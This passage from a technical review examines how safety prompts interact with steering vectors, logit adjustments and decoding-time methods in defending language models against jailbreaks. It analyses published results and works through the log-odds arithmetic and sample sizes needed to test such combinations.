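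Under the additive rule, a vector should shift the log-odds by the same amount for every request, but this one shifted them about three times as much on HarmBench as on WildJailbreak. Averaging easy and hard jailbreaks together could cause part of the difference. The vector also comes from harmful requests in a safety training set, and disguised requests may have hidden states in a different region from those requests, as Goyal and Daumé suggested about vectors against over-refusal.

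Zheng and colleagues did not test the vector without the prompt, so the interaction can't be calculated. Under the additive rule, the vector would shift the log-odds on HarmBench by the same amount without the prompt, and attack success would be about 20% in all three models. A higher rate would mean that the vector needs the prompt to work well, and a lower rate would mean that the two overlap. The comparison includes AlphaSteer, a method that only steers, which lowered the 14B model's rate from 38.0% to 30.8%. But AlphaSteer uses a different vector, so its result doesn't show how this vector would perform alone.

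It is also unclear whether the extra safety requires a vector. ReasoningGuard, which Zheng and colleagues class as a prompt-based method, had lower attack success than Self-Guard on HarmBench in the two larger models (3.5% and 1.5%). It also had lower attack success in all three models on FORTRESS, a test of national security and public safety risks. The researchers tuned the vector's layer and strength on another 200 harmful requests but used only one wording of the prompt.

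The side effects were small. The F1 score on XSTest, which combines errors on harmful and harmless questions, rose with the prompt and fell slightly when the vector was added. In the 4B model, for example, it went from 0.861 to 0.925 and then to 0.893. Since attacks succeeded less often with the vector, the fall probably reflects more refusals of harmless questions, but the combined score doesn't show which errors increased. Accuracy on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, stayed within 2 points of the undefended model's.

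Zheng and colleagues also added up the probabilities of refusal words at the position right after a word such as "harmful" or "illegal" in the reasoning. The vector raised this sum, on average, for every model and benchmark. But their list of refusal words includes "so", "therefore", "thus", "hence" and "consequently", which could just as well introduce a decision to answer. Attack success is better evidence that the vector makes the model more likely to refuse.

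### Instruction vectors with the written instruction

Outside safety, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, tested vectors for instructions about format, length, and words to include or avoid. They covered all four conditions: neither the instruction nor the vector, the instruction alone, the vector alone, and both together. The models were Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2. Each vector is the difference between the mean hidden states for requests with and without the instruction.

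For format instructions, such as answering in JSON or in lowercase, steering without the written instruction raised accuracy from about 10% to about 30% on average. With the instruction in the prompt, accuracy was between 60% and 90% before steering. Adding steering noticeably improved only two of the four models, and only the gain in Phi-3 was statistically significant.

A ceiling on accuracy doesn't fully explain this. Going from 10% to 30% adds about 1.35 to the log-odds, and the same increase would take a model from 60% to 85%, or from 75% to 92%. Gains that large should have been visible in more than two models, so the effects of the vector and the instruction seem to overlap even when measured in log-odds.

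The way Stolfo and colleagues set the strength makes some overlap inevitable. With $u$ as the vector scaled to length 1, they add $c\,u$ at every token, where

$$c = \bar z - h^\top u$$

and $\bar z$ is the average projection onto $u$ for requests that contain the instruction. Suppose $\bar z = 10$. If a request without the instruction has a projection of 2, the method adds 8. If the written instruction has already moved the projection to 9, the method adds only 1. The dose shrinks when the prompt is working, which avoids overcorrection but leaves the vector little to contribute. The researchers also switched steering off for any instruction where no layer had improved the results on separate test prompts.

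The length experiments used a fixed strength instead. Phi-3 received written limits of one to five sentences, and adding a vector for general brevity made it keep to the limit significantly more often at all five settings. The prompt specified the exact limit, while the vector pushed towards shorter answers in general. A safety policy could be split in a similar way, with the details and exceptions in the prompt and a general push towards caution from the vector.

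In a result that matters for safety, Stolfo and colleagues first built vectors from requests not to use a certain word, then projected them onto the vocabulary and found that they made the word more likely. This was apparently because the hidden states reflected the mention of the word more strongly than the "not". Subtracting a vector for including the word worked better. In Gemma 2 2B, this significantly reduced unwanted words even when the prompt already prohibited them, but in Phi-3 the effect was significant only without the written instruction.

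A safety prompt that says not to produce harmful content has the same structure. Self-Guard's vector comes from such a prompt and makes the models safer, so the problem does not always occur. Still, projecting such a vector onto the vocabulary is an easy way to check for the problem before using the vector.

Steering also made responses somewhat worse. GPT-4o scored each response by answering five yes-or-no questions about it, without seeing the added instruction. When the instruction was in the prompt, steering lowered the scores slightly in three models and more in Gemma 2 2B. In a few cases, the steered model repeated itself or wrote nonsense.

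### Emphasising an instruction while searching for a good answer

IBM's *Composite Steering for Truthfulness*, a notebook for the AI Steerability 360 toolkit, combines PASTA, an edit inside the model, with DeAL, a decoding-time method. PASTA makes a few attention heads attend more to a chosen part of the prompt, here an instruction to answer truthfully and avoid common misconceptions. DeAL extends several possible continuations by 15 to 25 tokens, scores them by comparing them with the known correct and incorrect answers to the question, and keeps the best.

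The test used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 147 questions from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, with five answers per question. A larger Qwen model judged whether the answers were true and informative. These are the results for a PASTA strength of 20 and a DeAL lookahead of 20 tokens:

| Method | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 27.9% | 86.9% |
| PASTA | 27.3% | 89.7% |
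| DeAL | 42.3% | 64.9% |
| Both | 49.5% | 65.6% |

PASTA had no effect on truthfulness by itself, but adding it to DeAL raised DeAL's truthfulness score by 7 points. The two methods seem to reinforce each other, with a positive interaction of 0.32 in log-odds. Miehling and colleagues, who developed the toolkit, suggest that the emphasised instruction gives DeAL's search better continuations to choose from.

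But the result may also be due to chance. The interaction has a standard error of about 0.16 if the 735 answers in each condition are treated as independent, and it is the largest among the six combinations that used a PASTA strength of 5 or 20. The other five range from −0.06 to 0.28. Interactions of up to 0.20 also appear at a strength of 1, where PASTA should leave attention unchanged.

IBM plots truthfulness against informativeness and finds that most of the best trade-offs come from the combination. But the combination was tried at nine settings and each method alone at only three, so it had more chances to do well. DeAL's score also relies on the reference answers to the test questions, which aren't available in ordinary use. The notebook is therefore more useful as a template for testing combinations than as evidence that they work.

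### A safety prompt with a logit adjustment

None of the studies above tests an aligned model on the same requests with and without a safety prompt and with and without a logit adjustment. However, part of how the two interact follows from the arithmetic of logits.

When the adjustment is fixed, its effect at a single step adds exactly to the prompt's effect, because the adjustment is the same with any prompt. An adjustment based on margins, like SASA's, can vary with the prompt, because the prompt shifts the hidden states used to compute the margins.

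Candidate lists can create true synergy. Suppose a jailbreak has left "Sure" at 92% and "Sorry" at 8%, so that SASA's 90% cut-off leaves "Sure" as the only candidate. If a safety prompt and an adjustment each add 2 to the log-odds of "Sorry", its final probability is:

| | No safety prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0% | 39% |
| Adjustment | 0% | 83% |

The adjustment doesn't help until the prompt has put "Sorry" on the list of candidates. Miehling and colleagues give a similar explanation for PASTA and DeAL, and SafeSteer similarly uses an image vector to bring refusals within reach of its probe. The adjustment also has no effect if the prompt raises the probability of "Sorry" above 90%, because "Sorry" is then the only candidate.

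Attack success depends on the whole reply, so only an experiment can show how these effects combine over many tokens. The experiment should use requests that the model often answers harmfully, because a low attack success rate greatly increases the sample size needed. Suppose the safety prompt and the steering vector each lower the log-odds of a harmful answer by 1.5, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an interaction that doubles or halves the odds. In each of the four conditions (neither defence, each alone, and both), they would need roughly 900 requests if attacks succeed 40% of the time without a defence, or 9,500 if attacks succeed 5% of the time.
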